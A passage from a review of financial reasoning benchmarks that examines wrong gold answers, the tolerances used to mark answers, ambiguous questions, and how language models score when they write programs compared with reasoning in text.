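Human scores on other financial tests are not much better. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) cites a human baseline of 82.8 percent for its questions about company reports. Two annotators answered 46 of the questions separately, and reviewers settled disagreements by reading the report and revised the gold answer if the annotator who wrote it had made the mistake. People, like models, easily confused a division's figures with the whole company's and missed headers or footnotes on the previous page.

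### Wrong gold answers

*run_finqa_direct.py* also contains two worked examples with doubtful answers, presumably copied from FinQA itself. One asks what percentage of a company's 2011 distribution sales came from printing papers and graphic arts supplies. The text gives sales of these products as $3.5 billion in 2012 and $4.0 billion in 2011, and the table gives total distribution sales in 2011 as $6,630 million.

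| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in the script | 3,500 ÷ 6,630 | 52.8% |
| Using the 2011 figure | 4,000 ÷ 6,630 | 60.3% |

The recorded answer divides a 2012 figure by a 2011 total. This is a value grounding error, and a model that made the same error would get credit.

The other example asks for the highest ending balance of an allowance. The ending balances in the table are 46, 47 and 49, but the recorded answer is 51, the opening balance of the earliest year. One could defend 51 as the closing balance of the year before the table starts, though few readers would take the question that way.

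Two of the script's four examples have doubtful answers. Four examples are far too few to estimate an error rate, but Codex also had to follow them as a pattern.

Gold programs can be wrong too. *FinanceReasoning* prints one from FinCode, a set of 47 finance problems. An investor buys a five-year bond with a 6 percent coupon (its yearly interest payment) at a price of 89.4535 and sells it after four years. The task is to find the investor's yearly return. The original program calculated the coupon from the purchase price instead of the face value of 100, and counted it only once. The purchase price cancels out, so the program returns 1.99 percent whatever the investor paid. This did not match the recorded answer of 3.77 percent, which was also wrong. Tang and colleagues corrected the answer to 8.71 percent.

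*FinMMDocR* (Tang, E and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of questions about long financial documents, gives an idea of how often gold programs are wrong before anyone checks them. The team wrote 600 new questions about Chinese research reports, with two language models drafting the annotations. They discarded 159 of the 759 drafts, then corrected the Python solution in 80 of the remaining 600 (13 percent), the evidence in 451 and the wording of the question in 36. These corrections came before release, so they don't show that the published set is faulty, but they do show why a gold program needs checking as much as a generated one.

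### The FinanceReasoning audit

*FinanceReasoning* also contains the largest audit of published questions. Tang and colleagues had eight graduate students and two chartered financial analysts check four existing sets. Two of these, CodeFinQA and CodeTAT-QA, contain questions from FinQA and TAT-QA with solutions in Python. The researchers then tested the DeepSeek models V3 and R1 on both the original and the revised questions.

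| Dataset | Questions | Answers corrected | Questions reworded | Share changed | V3, before and after (%) | R1, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeFinQA | 795 | 55 | 58 | 14.21% | 61.76, 85.41 | 60.88, 87.42 |
| CodeTAT-QA | 288 | 19 | 9 | 9.72% | 89.24, 91.67 | 89.58, 93.75 |
| FinCode | 47 | 6 | 1 | 14.89% | 80.85, 87.72 | 82.98, 95.74 |
| FinanceMath | 200 | 15 | 45 | 30.00% | 58.50, 59.50 | 71.00, 83.50 |

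The changes that Tang and colleagues count cannot explain the whole rise in scores on CodeFinQA. V3 went from 491 right answers to 679, a gain of 188, but they changed only 113 questions. Even if V3 had failed all 113 before and solved them all afterwards, its score would have risen only to 75.97 percent. At least 75 more right answers must therefore come from questions that they did not count as changed, and at least 98 for R1.

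The marking became stricter, so it does not explain the higher scores. The original rule for CodeFinQA accepted answers within 1 percent of the gold answer, while Tang and colleagues allow 0.2 percent. On an unchanged question, a tighter margin cannot raise the score.

The extra gains most likely come from clearer instructions about the form of the answer. The new rules specify each answer's unit, percentage format, sign and number of decimals. Two of the five updates printed in the appendix add "as a percentage" to the question, and a third adds the number of decimals. A model that gives 0.096 when the gold answer is 9.562 percent is off by 99 percent and would be marked wrong under any reasonable tolerance, but adding "as a percentage" to the question can fix that. If Tang and colleagues added such instructions to many questions without counting them as changes, that would account for the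 extra gains. They don't break down the rise by cause, so a different prompt or a rerun may also have contributed.

One of these updates fixed an unfair CodeTAT-QA question, which asked for the change in total cost of revenue between 2019 and 2018. The table gives 48,881 for 2019 and 51,896 for 2018, so most people would answer −3,015. The gold answer was −5.81, the percentage change, which the revised question asks for.

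The audit did not fix every error. One CodeFinQA question asked about debt due in 2006, although the table starts with debt due in 2007. Its gold answer, 9.562 percent, is the share of the total that was due in 2011. The revised question asks about 2011, but it also changes the balance date to December 31, 2011, while the table shows what the company owed at the end of 2006. It still doesn't ask for a share of the total, only for an answer as a percentage.

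The corrections also changed which model came out ahead on CodeFinQA. V3 led R1 by 7 questions on the original version, but R1 led by 16 on the revised one. On FinanceMath, R1's lead grew from 12.5 points to 24. So the faults in the original questions hid much of the reasoning model's advantage.

### How close is close enough?

Researchers disagree about how far an answer may be from the gold answer. *RusFinChain* (2026), a Russian benchmark of financial reasoning, allows an error of 5 percent. *FinMMDocR* allows 0.2 percent, like *FinanceReasoning*, and its introduction criticizes margins of 1 percent as too loose for real financial work. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* allowed 0.1 percent when it marked written reasoning on FinQA. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) allows no error by default but also reports accuracy at looser thresholds. If the gold answer is 543 million, for example, an answer of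 543.1 million is wrong by default but right at the 0.1 percent threshold.

The question about non-vested shares shows how much this matters. The exact answer is −0.064304.

| Answer given | Error | Within 5% | Within 1% | Within 0.2% | Within 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.0643 | 0.007% | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| −0.0642 | 0.16% | yes | yes | yes | no |
| −0.064 | 0.47% | yes | yes | no | no |
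| −0.065 | 1.08% | yes | no | no | no |
| −6.43 | about 9,900% | no | no | no | no |
| 0.0643 | 200% | no | no | no | no |

An analyst would accept −0.064, the right answer rounded to three decimals, but it fails under a 0.2 percent tolerance. The three-year average computed with a miscopied figure in *TAT-LLM* is only 0.26 percent off, so it passes under a 1 percent tolerance. When a properly rounded answer is further from the gold answer than a wrong one, no single tolerance can accept the rounded answer and reject the wrong one. A tight tolerance is fair only if the question states how many decimals to give, as the revised questions in *FinanceReasoning* do.

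A loose margin can also hide disputes over the gold answer. The American Water Works answer of 17,290 is 0.9 percent below FinQA's questionable gold answer of 17,447, so it would pass with a 1 percent margin and fail with a 0.2 percent margin.

*RusFinChain* bases its 5 percent on auditing, where smaller deviations are generally considered immaterial. But that is a judgement about the accounts as a whole, and it isn't clear that it carries over to a single growth rate. *RusFinChain* also reports a score that falls smoothly as the relative error δ grows:

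$$\exp\left(-\frac{\delta^2}{2 \times 0.05^2}\right)$$

An answer that is 1 percent off scores 0.98, one that is 6 percent off scores 0.49, and one that is 50 percent off scores almost zero. This avoids the sudden drop at 5 percent, but a slightly wrong formula still gets nearly full credit.

Cho and colleagues instead require the two answers to agree after rounding to the number of decimals in either one. Read literally, this rule accepts −0.1 when the correct answer is −0.0643. That rarely matters for a program, whose result usually has many decimals, but it would matter for a model that writes its own answer.

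### Percentages and ratios

In the table above, −6.43 is marked wrong at every tolerance, although a person would read it as −6.43 percent. FinQA's own gold programs return ratios such as −0.303, but the accompanying written answers are often percentages such as −30.3%.

Researchers therefore have to choose which one to compare a model's answer with. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) uses FinQA's written answer when it contains a single percentage. It rounds both answers to the number of decimals in the written one, and rejects a plain number where the written answer is a percentage. If the written answer for the shares question is −6.4%, this rule accepts −6.43% but rejects −0.0643, which is what the gold program returns.

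Some marking scripts avoid this by also accepting 100 times the gold answer or a hundredth of it. That rule would accept FINDER's answer of 21.3 where the gold answer is 0.213, but it would also accept a genuine scale error of the same size.

*Fin-R1* (2025), which describes a language model trained for financial reasoning, uses another language model as a judge to mark answers, because correct answers often differ in decimals or notation. Such a judge can recognise that 0.0643 and 6.43 percent are the same number. But its verdicts depend on its prompt, which in *Fin-R1* had to be adjusted through repeated experiments. Two studies with different judges may therefore mark the same answers differently.

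### Questions with more than one right answer

Some questions have several correct answers, and the dataset records only one. *FinanceReasoning* gives the example of a question that asks for "the range of" a quantity, where the answer could be 70.18 to 81.05 or the difference, 10.87.

*FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 173 such questions, built from American and Chinese company filings. Each question has a default reading, which a non-expert might assume, and an intended one, which a separate piece of context identifies. For example, Meta's filing lists 2023 operating income of $46.75 billion for the whole company and $62.87 billion for its Family of Apps division.

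Wang and colleagues marked the same answers against both readings. GPT-4o, which could search the filings but not ask questions, scored 37.0 percent against the default readings and 12.1 percent against the intended ones. The models were able to find the figures, since the five tested with the context in the prompt scored between 90.2 and 95.4 percent.

The threefold gap partly reflects how Wang and colleagues selected their questions, so it does not show that FinQA scores are three times too high. They kept only ambiguous questions and dropped any for which a model found the intended answer without the context in at least two of ten attempts, which guarantees a low score on the intended readings. The choice of readings is also debatable, since most people who ask for Meta's operating income probably mean the whole company's, which *FinInteract* treats as the less obvious reading.

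The result about human annotators is more relevant to older datasets. When Wang and colleagues showed annotators only the question and the passage, the annotators recorded the default reading as the gold answer 66 percent of the time. FinQA's annotators knew what they meant because they wrote their own questions, but a model has only the wording. The annotator of the American Water Works question wanted interest and penalties included, and nothing in the question indicates that.

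### What this means for old leaderboard scores

The audit suggests that many published FinQA scores for prompted language models are too low, possibly by 10 or 20 points where the marking was strict about ratios and percentages. Trained systems such as FinQANet lose far fewer points this way, because they learned FinQA's conventions from thousands of examples and return ratios in the same form as the gold programs. Comparisons between the two kinds of system therefore probably favour the trained ones.

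Scores from different papers are hard to compare even for the same model and dataset, since each paper may use its own tolerance, percentage rule and prompt. A lead of two or three points over a score copied from another paper is weak evidence that a method is better. Comparisons within one paper are safer because every system is marked the same way, but the reversal between V3 and R1 shows that faulty questions can still change the ranking.

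Scores near the top of the scale are the hardest to interpret. The audit corrected the answers to 6.9 percent of the CodeFinQA questions. If FinQA has a similar share of wrong answers, a perfect analyst would score about 93 percent, close to the 91 percent that professionals scored. A system could then score well above 93 percent only by reproducing the annotators' mistakes.

Wrong gold answers also account for a growing share of failures as models improve. If a model never matches a wrong gold answer, such answers would explain less than a fifth of the failures for FinQANet, which failed on about 39 percent of the questions, but more than half for a model that fails on 12 percent.

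## Program output compared with written reasoning in newer models

In early experiments with Codex and GPT-4, programs scored 16 to 24 points higher than written reasoning on FinQA, and later they also helped with indicators from annual reports. Most of the FinQA gain came from having code do the arithmetic, which those models did badly. Newer models calculate better, so the gain should be smaller, and for some models it may have disappeared.

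Which method is more reliable also depends on whether "reliable" means being right more often, giving the same answer each time, or being easier for a person to check. Nearly all the experiments measure only how often the answer is right.

### The same questions answered both ways

For *FinanceReasoning*, Tang and colleagues had thirteen models answer the same questions with written reasoning and with a Python program. The questions supply every fact needed, so the comparison doesn't test whether models can find facts in a long report.

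A formula grades the difficulty of each question from its gold program:

$$rc = \ln(\max(o, 1)) + \ln(\max(l + p, 1))$$

Here $o$ is the number of operators, $l$ the number of lines of code and $p$ the number of pairs of brackets. The Python program for the Garmin question has three operators, seven lines and no brackets, so its difficulty would be ln 3 + ln 7, or about 3.04, which is close to the average for the medium questions. The 1,000 easy questions average 1.77 operators, the 1,000 medium ones 3.79, and the 238 hard ones 10.12.

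The table orders the models by their score with written reasoning on the hard questions. An asterisk marks a reasoning model. The last three columns give the change in score, in percentage points, when the model wrote programs instead.

| Model | Hard, written reasoning (%) | Hard, program (%) | Change, hard | Change, medium | Change, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.4 | 71.4 | +21.0 | +6.7 | +1.5 |
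| Llama 3.1 405B | 51.7 | 70.2 | +18.5 | +6.0 | +1.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview* | 63.5 | 61.8 | −1.7 | −8.3 | −8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 65.1 | 82.4 | +17.3 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.6 | 83.6 | +18.0 | +3.3 | +1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.8 | 75.6 | +8.8 | +2.1 | −0.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.5 | 83.6 | +15.1 | +2.5 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking* | 70.6 | 81.5 | +10.9 | +2.0 | −2.2 |
| o1-mini* | 71.4 | 83.6 | +12.2 | +0.7 | +1.4 |
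| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 72.3 | 83.6 | +11.3 | −0.9 | +0.5 |
| o3-mini* | 77.3 | 84.0 | +6.7 | +0.8 | −0.7 |
| o1* | 81.1 | 89.1 | +8.0 | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1* | 83.2 | 85.3 | +2.1 | −1.3 | −0.6 |

Twelve of the thirteen models answered more of the hard questions correctly with programs than with written reasoning. GPT-4o answered 43 more correctly and o1 answered 19 more. DeepSeek-R1 answered only five more, which could easily be luck. Even if the two methods had differed on only five questions, all five would favor the same method by chance about one time in sixteen.

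On the easy questions, for every model except QwQ-32B-Preview, switching from written reasoning to programs changed the score by no more than 2.2 points. R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking did slightly worse with programs. Over the whole dataset, R1 got about 2,007 questions right with written reasoning and 1,993 with programs. The averages Tang and colleagues report for R1, 88.0 and 88.1 percent, are closer because they give the 238 hard questions the same weight as the 1,000 easy ones.

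### Why long calculations benefit most

Most models scored about the same when they wrote programs. Nine of the thirteen scored between 81.5 and 89.1 percent on the hard questions with programs, while the same nine ranged from 65.1 to 83.2 percent with written reasoning. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Pro each got 199 of the 238 right with programs. These models seem to set up the calculations about equally well and to differ mainly in how accurately they carry them out.

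More operations give a model more chances to slip. If a slip were equally likely at each operation, GPT-4o's scores on the hard questions would imply a rate of about 2.4 percent per operation. Applying that rate to the other questions predicts its scores with written reasoning:

| Questions | Average operators | GPT-4o, program (%) | Written reasoning, predicted (%) | Written reasoning, actual (%) |
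|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.77 | 88.1 | 84.4 | 86.8 |
| Medium | 3.79 | 87.9 | 80.3 | 84.6 |
| Hard | 10.12 | 83.6 | 65.6 (used to set the rate) | 65.6 |

GPT-4o did better on the easy and medium questions than a constant error rate per operation would predict, so the operations in the hard questions must be harder as well as more numerous. The hard questions include problems such as option prices and mortgages, where a model working without running code has to estimate logarithms or large powers, which is much harder than dividing one figure by another.

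Two features of the dataset probably favour programs. About two thirds of the hard questions are new, and GPT-4o drafted the new questions from a library of Python functions before experts corrected them, so each has a tidy solution in Python. The tolerance of 0.2 percent also means that an answer can be marked wrong for a small rounding error that an analyst might not care about.

QwQ-32B-Preview, an experimental reasoning model from Alibaba, is the exception. It answered about 173 fewer of the 2,238 questions correctly with programs than with written reasoning, and its losses were largest on the questions with the easiest arithmetic. The most likely cause is poor coding, since QVQ-72B-Preview, a similar Alibaba model, wrote code that rarely ran in FinMMR. Reasoning models in general don't have this problem, as programs helped every other one in the table on the hard questions.

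### The cost in tokens

Companies usually pay for a model's output by the token, so the length of an answer matters. These are the totals for the 238 hard questions:

| Model | Written reasoning (thousand tokens) | Program (thousand tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 173 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 215 | 58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90 | 110 |
| o3-mini | 374 | 328 |
| o1 | 695 | 505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 742 | 743 |

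(Tang and colleagues label these columns as the easy questions in their appendix, but the labels seem to be reversed. Their main text uses the same figures for the hard questions, and o1, which wrote programs only for those, has an entry only there.)

GPT-4o with programs answered 199 hard questions correctly using 54,000 tokens. R1 with written reasoning answered 198 correctly using 742,000 tokens, nearly fourteen times as many. If cost matters, the difference in tokens is a stronger argument for programs than the difference in accuracy.

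Eleven of the thirteen models used fewer tokens with programs than with written reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used more, and R1 used about 3,100 tokens per question either way, evidently because it reasons at length before it writes any code.

### One model reasons, another writes the code

R1 did best on the hard questions when the models reasoned in text, but o1 did better when both wrote programs. Tang and colleagues conclude that R1 is better at reasoning in text and o1 at programming. They therefore tried having R1 reason through the problem and a second model turn that reasoning into Python, ignoring the numbers R1 calculated. An interpreter then runs the code.

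When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote programs from R1's reasoning, the pair answered 209 of the 238 questions correctly (87.82 percent). That is 11 more than R1's written reasoning and 6 more than R1's own programs. Claude's code corrected 91.7 percent of R1's calculation errors, which matches 11 out of 12, so the whole gain over R1's written reasoning probably came from correct arithmetic. GPT-4o was a less effective programmer because it followed R1's reasoning less faithfully.

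Splitting the work between R1 and Claude still gets three fewer questions right than o1 with programs, and it costs more than R1 alone because Claude's tokens must also be paid for. The method is similar to the calculator that Tan and colleagues added to written reasoning, except that the second model can write any program rather than only simple equations.

Once the arithmetic is right, most of the remaining difficulty is choosing the formula. Tang and colleagues tested this by searching their library of 3,133 financial functions and giving the model the most relevant ones. This worked best when GPT-4o wrote the search query and picked up to three functions from the results. GPT-4o's score with programs then rose from 83.19 to 91.60 percent, a gain of 20 questions, and passed o1's. R1 with written reasoning gained 9 questions. Giving the models passages from financial articles instead slightly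 lowered both scores.

One of R1's failures shows what a function can add. The question asks how much value an investment manager added by choosing securities, as opposed to choosing how much to put into each type of asset:

| Asset type | Portfolio return minus benchmark return | Benchmark weight | Portfolio weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 10 points | 35% | 50% |
| Bonds | 4 points | 35% | 30% |
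| International | −3 points | 30% | 20% |

R1 multiplied the differences by the benchmark weights and got 3.5 + 1.4 − 0.9 = 4.0 percent. The function uses the portfolio weights, which gives 5.0 + 1.2 − 0.6 = 5.6 percent, the gold answer. R1's arithmetic was right, so an interpreter would have returned 4.0 too. (Analysts use both definitions, so the function here mainly told R1 which one the question's author had in mind.)

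### Credit card agreements: two opposite results

The evidence outside *FinanceReasoning* is more mixed. *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (Hiray, Shah and colleagues, 2025) introduced FinLitQA, a set of more than 4,300 questions about real credit card agreements. Having models write programs raised coverage, the share of questions that got an answer, but lowered accuracy.

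Hiray, Shah and colleagues (2026) published a paper with the same main title and a smaller dataset, CreditCardQA, which seems to be a reworked version of FinLitQA. CreditCardQA has 1,800 questions on 27 agreements. They gave eleven models the whole agreement, typically about 9,000 words, and found that programs improved every model's accuracy when answers within 5 percent counted as correct.

| Model | Written reasoning, within 0.2% (%) | Program, within 0.2% (%) | Change, within 0.2% | Change, within 5% |
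|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.0 | 70.9 | +8.9 | +6.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 63.6 | 71.1 | +7.5 | +6.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.3 | 69.8 | +6.5 | +5.7 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 61.1 | 66.5 | +5.4 | +2.3 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 64.1 | 68.4 | +4.3 | +4.5 |
| GLM-4.6 | 65.0 | 68.2 | +3.2 | +3.0 |
| GPT-5 | 70.4 | 72.4 | +2.0 | +2.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.0 | 72.0 | +2.0 | +2.3 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 70.5 | 71.5 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
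| GPT-OSS-20B | 66.8 | 67.6 | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.0 | 68.9 | −1.1 | +0.9 |

GPT-5-mini did slightly worse with programs at the stricter tolerance. As in *FinanceReasoning*, models with weaker written reasoning gained the most, and programs narrowed the gap between models. QwQ-32B, the finished version of the model that lost accuracy with programs in *FinanceReasoning*, had the second-largest gain here.

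The opposite results could have several causes. One is how unanswered questions are counted. Suppose written reasoning produces 80 answers to 100 questions and 60 are right, while programs produce 95 answers and 68 are right. Programs then give more right answers in total, but a smaller share of their answers is right, 72 percent compared with 75. If FinLitQA's accuracy ignores unanswered questions, the two results may not conflict. Another possible cause is that the two versions differ in their questions.

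The way answers are marked may also affect the comparison. About a fifth of the answers in CreditCardQA are categories, such as which of two fees applies, but programs often return a number instead. Asked whether a $1,000 transaction costs $5 or 5 percent, QwQ-32B answered $50, which is 5 percent of $1,000, and Hiray and colleagues marked it right by hand. They usually reviewed 30 to 100 answers per model, but they reviewed slightly more than 150 for QwQ-32B's programs. That is over 8 percent of the questions, which is more than the model's whole accuracy gain from using programs. An automatic script would have marked some of these correct programs wrong, so an earlier study with less hand marking could have found that programs reduce accuracy.

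The newer result is more convincing because it covers eleven named models and gives their scores at two tolerances. But the strongest models gain only one or two points, so a change in how answers are marked could reverse the gain.

### Rules instead of arithmetic

The gains on credit card agreements don't seem to come mainly from arithmetic. Small slips and rounding errors would usually fall within a 5 percent tolerance, so if programs mainly prevented those, the gain should nearly vanish when the tolerance goes from 0.2 to 5 percent. But the average gain across the eleven models fell only from 3.7 to 3.3 points. Programs may help because code makes a model state a rule explicitly. One agreement sets the minimum payment at 2 percent of the balance or $15, whichever is greater. For a balance of $700, the right line of code is:

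```python
ans = max(0.02 * 700, 15)
```

If a model leaves out the minimum, it writes `0.02 * 700` and returns $14. Writing the calculation in Python might make it more likely to include `max`, but doesn't guarantee it.

Hiray and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers from GPT-OSS-120B and found that 35 applied the wrong formula or rule, 27 missed a condition and 7 contained a calculation error (an answer could have more than one type of error). The calculation errors were mostly in arithmetic or dates, such as counting 30 days in a month that has 31.

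A question about a cash advance shows how easily a model can miss a rule. A cardholder will have $200 in 15 days and wants to know how much to withdraw now, at a yearly interest rate of 29.24 percent. The question gives the interest rate but not the bank's 5 percent fee, which is in the agreement. The gold calculation is

$$\frac{200}{1.05 \times \left(1 + \frac{0.2924 \times 15}{365}\right)} = 188.21$$

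and the recorded answer is 188. Leaving out the fee gives 197.63, which is 5.1 percent too high and so only just fails at the looser tolerance.

Hiray and colleagues analyzed GPT-OSS-120B's answers to questions about these agreements with a logistic regression, which estimates how each feature of a question changes the odds of a right answer. Each extra step raised the odds by about 39 percent, while a comparison, such as checking whether a payment is below a threshold, cut them by about 74 percent. They suggest that more steps make the model apply the contract's conditions explicitly. According to *CreditQA*, the dataset's download page on Hugging Face, the questions range from one step to 27, but the average is 4.4 operations, well below the hard questions in *FinanceReasoning*. The low average may be why GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro gained so little.

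### Long filings and specialist formulas

Zhao, Long and colleagues (2024), in *DocMath-Eval*, compared the two methods on 48 models and four sets of questions. The results for GPT-4o changed direction with the kind of question:

| Questions | Median words of text | Average operations | Program (%) | Written reasoning (%) | Experts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From FinQA and TAT-QA | 504 | 2.1 | 84.0 | 86.0 | 91 |
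| Hypothetical ("what if") questions on short documents | 251 | 2.3 | 69.5 | 76.5 | 84 |
| From MultiHiertt | 2,216 | 2.3 | 56.0 | 64.0 | 87 |
| New questions on complete company filings | 25,149 | 4.9 | 41.0 | 36.7 | 76 |

GPT-4o did better with programs only on the complete filings, which also have the longest calculations. This fits the pattern in *FinanceReasoning*, although the differences are 4 to 14 questions per set. In this test, the models read only the ten passages or tables that a retriever ranked highest, not a whole filing.

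All ten commercial models did better with programs on the complete filings, and eight of the ten had higher averages over the four sets. Many open models did much worse with programs. Qwen2-72B fell from an average of 52.4 percent with written reasoning to 16.4 percent with programs, and Yi-1.5-34B fell from 36.9 to 0.4 percent. Scores this low suggest that the code usually failed to run, or that the software couldn't find the code in the output. Llama 3 70B, released in the same year, gained almost nine points from programs, so open models of that period evidently varied a lot in their ability to write usable code.

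Zhao and colleagues limited each answer to 512 tokens, which may also have favoured programs. In *FinanceReasoning*, GPT-4o's written reasoning averaged about 430 tokens on medium questions and 730 on hard ones, but its programs averaged only 130 and 230. A 512-token limit would therefore cut off some written answers before they reached a number, but almost no programs.

Neither method came close to the experts' accuracy on the complete filings. Zhao and colleagues sorted 100 failures of GPT-3.5-turbo and attributed 39 to the retriever, 28 to calculation and 16 to misread tables. Better retrieval alone would not have been enough to match the experts, because GPT-4o's written reasoning reached only 42.0 percent accuracy even when it received the right passages.

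*FinanceMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tests specialist knowledge rather than the reading of long documents. Its updated results cover 51 models available in August 2024. The best score was 60.9 percent, which GPT-4o reached with written reasoning rather than programs. Experts scored 73 percent from memory and 92 percent when they could look things up.

One question shows why programs help less here. Company A owns 15 percent of Company B in 2018 and 50 percent in 2019, and the question asks how A's total liabilities change under proportionate consolidation, which adds A's share of B's liabilities to its own. The 2019 total is 900 + 0.5 × 650 = 1,225. The 2018 total is A's own 1,200, since a passive stake does not count, so liabilities rise by 25. A model answering with written reasoning gave 1,200. The arithmetic is simple, and a model that doesn't know the accounting method would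 write the wrong program.

### Which models the evidence covers

GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, both from the second half of 2025, are among the newest models in these comparisons. Programs raised their scores on credit card agreements by about one to two points. The comparisons don't include any model released in 2026.

Newer models still make calculation errors in written reasoning. *QuantEval* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 855 quantitative finance questions. GPT-5 did best, scoring 55.0 percent when prompted for written reasoning and 33.8 percent otherwise, while human experts scored 89.05 percent. Kang and colleagues found that models often identified the right formula but made mistakes in the arithmetic, the units or the choice of answer. The models were not allowed to write programs for these questions, so how much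 an interpreter would help remains unknown.

A separate part of *QuantEval* asked for trading strategies in Python that had to fit a fixed software framework. Only 53.3 percent of GPT-5's programs ran, compared with 65 percent of those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These programs are much longer than a growth rate calculation, but the results show that strong models can still fail to write working code for an unfamiliar interface.

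The biggest gap in the evidence concerns models that can choose when to run code, since the prompt dictated one method in all the comparisons above. A model with an interpreter can reason in words, run a short program for one step, and continue from the result. An absurd intermediate number would appear before the model gave its answer. Splitting the work between R1 and Claude came closest to this and beat both of R1's own methods.

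A model that chooses between writing a program and reasoning in words might get the benefit of programs on hard questions without the small losses on easy ones. To do so, it would have to identify when its own arithmetic is likely to be wrong. Models may not do this reliably, since R1 checked its mortgage calculation with a month-by-month schedule and still kept the wrong answer.

### Getting the same answer each time

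Consistency has received much less attention. Comparisons of programs with written reasoning report one score for each model and method. Some also avoid variation by design, as Hiray and colleagues did by setting the temperature to 0.

An interpreter always returns the same result for the same program. A company that saves its program for receivable days can run it again next year with new figures and know that the formula hasn't changed. With written reasoning, the model redoes the calculation each time, so the formula or the result may change.

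A model asked the same question twice may write two different programs. Kabra and colleagues found that programs were better calibrated than written reasoning, but only on maths problems. The unanimous errors on FinQA show that programs can also agree because they repeat the same misreading.

### Checking the work

Programs are clearly shorter to read than written reasoning. On the hard questions in *FinanceReasoning*, GPT-4o's programs averaged about 230 tokens and its written reasoning about 730. R1's output averaged about 3,100 tokens, though much of that is a chain of reasoning that a reader could skip if the output ends in a short program.

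Programs are also easier for software to check than written reasoning. *FinChain* builds its questions from explicit, executable steps, so a script can detect a wrong or missing step in a model's answer. This requires a correct chain of steps to compare with, which exists for a benchmark but not for an analyst's new question. Without one, a script can only test whether the code runs and whether the result passes any checks someone has written.

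An analyst checking written reasoning also has to redo the arithmetic, and R1's mistake in the mortgage question would have been hard to find without a calculator.

Omissions are harder to spot in either form. More than half of the GPT-OSS-120B errors that Hiray and colleagues examined involved a missed condition, and a program that leaves out the 5 percent fee looks complete to a reader who doesn't know the agreement. Written reasoning might make omissions a little easier to spot if the model quotes the clause it relies on, and code comments could help in the same way. None of these studies timed people as they looked for errors in the two forms, so the claim that programs are easier to check is based on what programs contain, not on measurements of the people who would use them.
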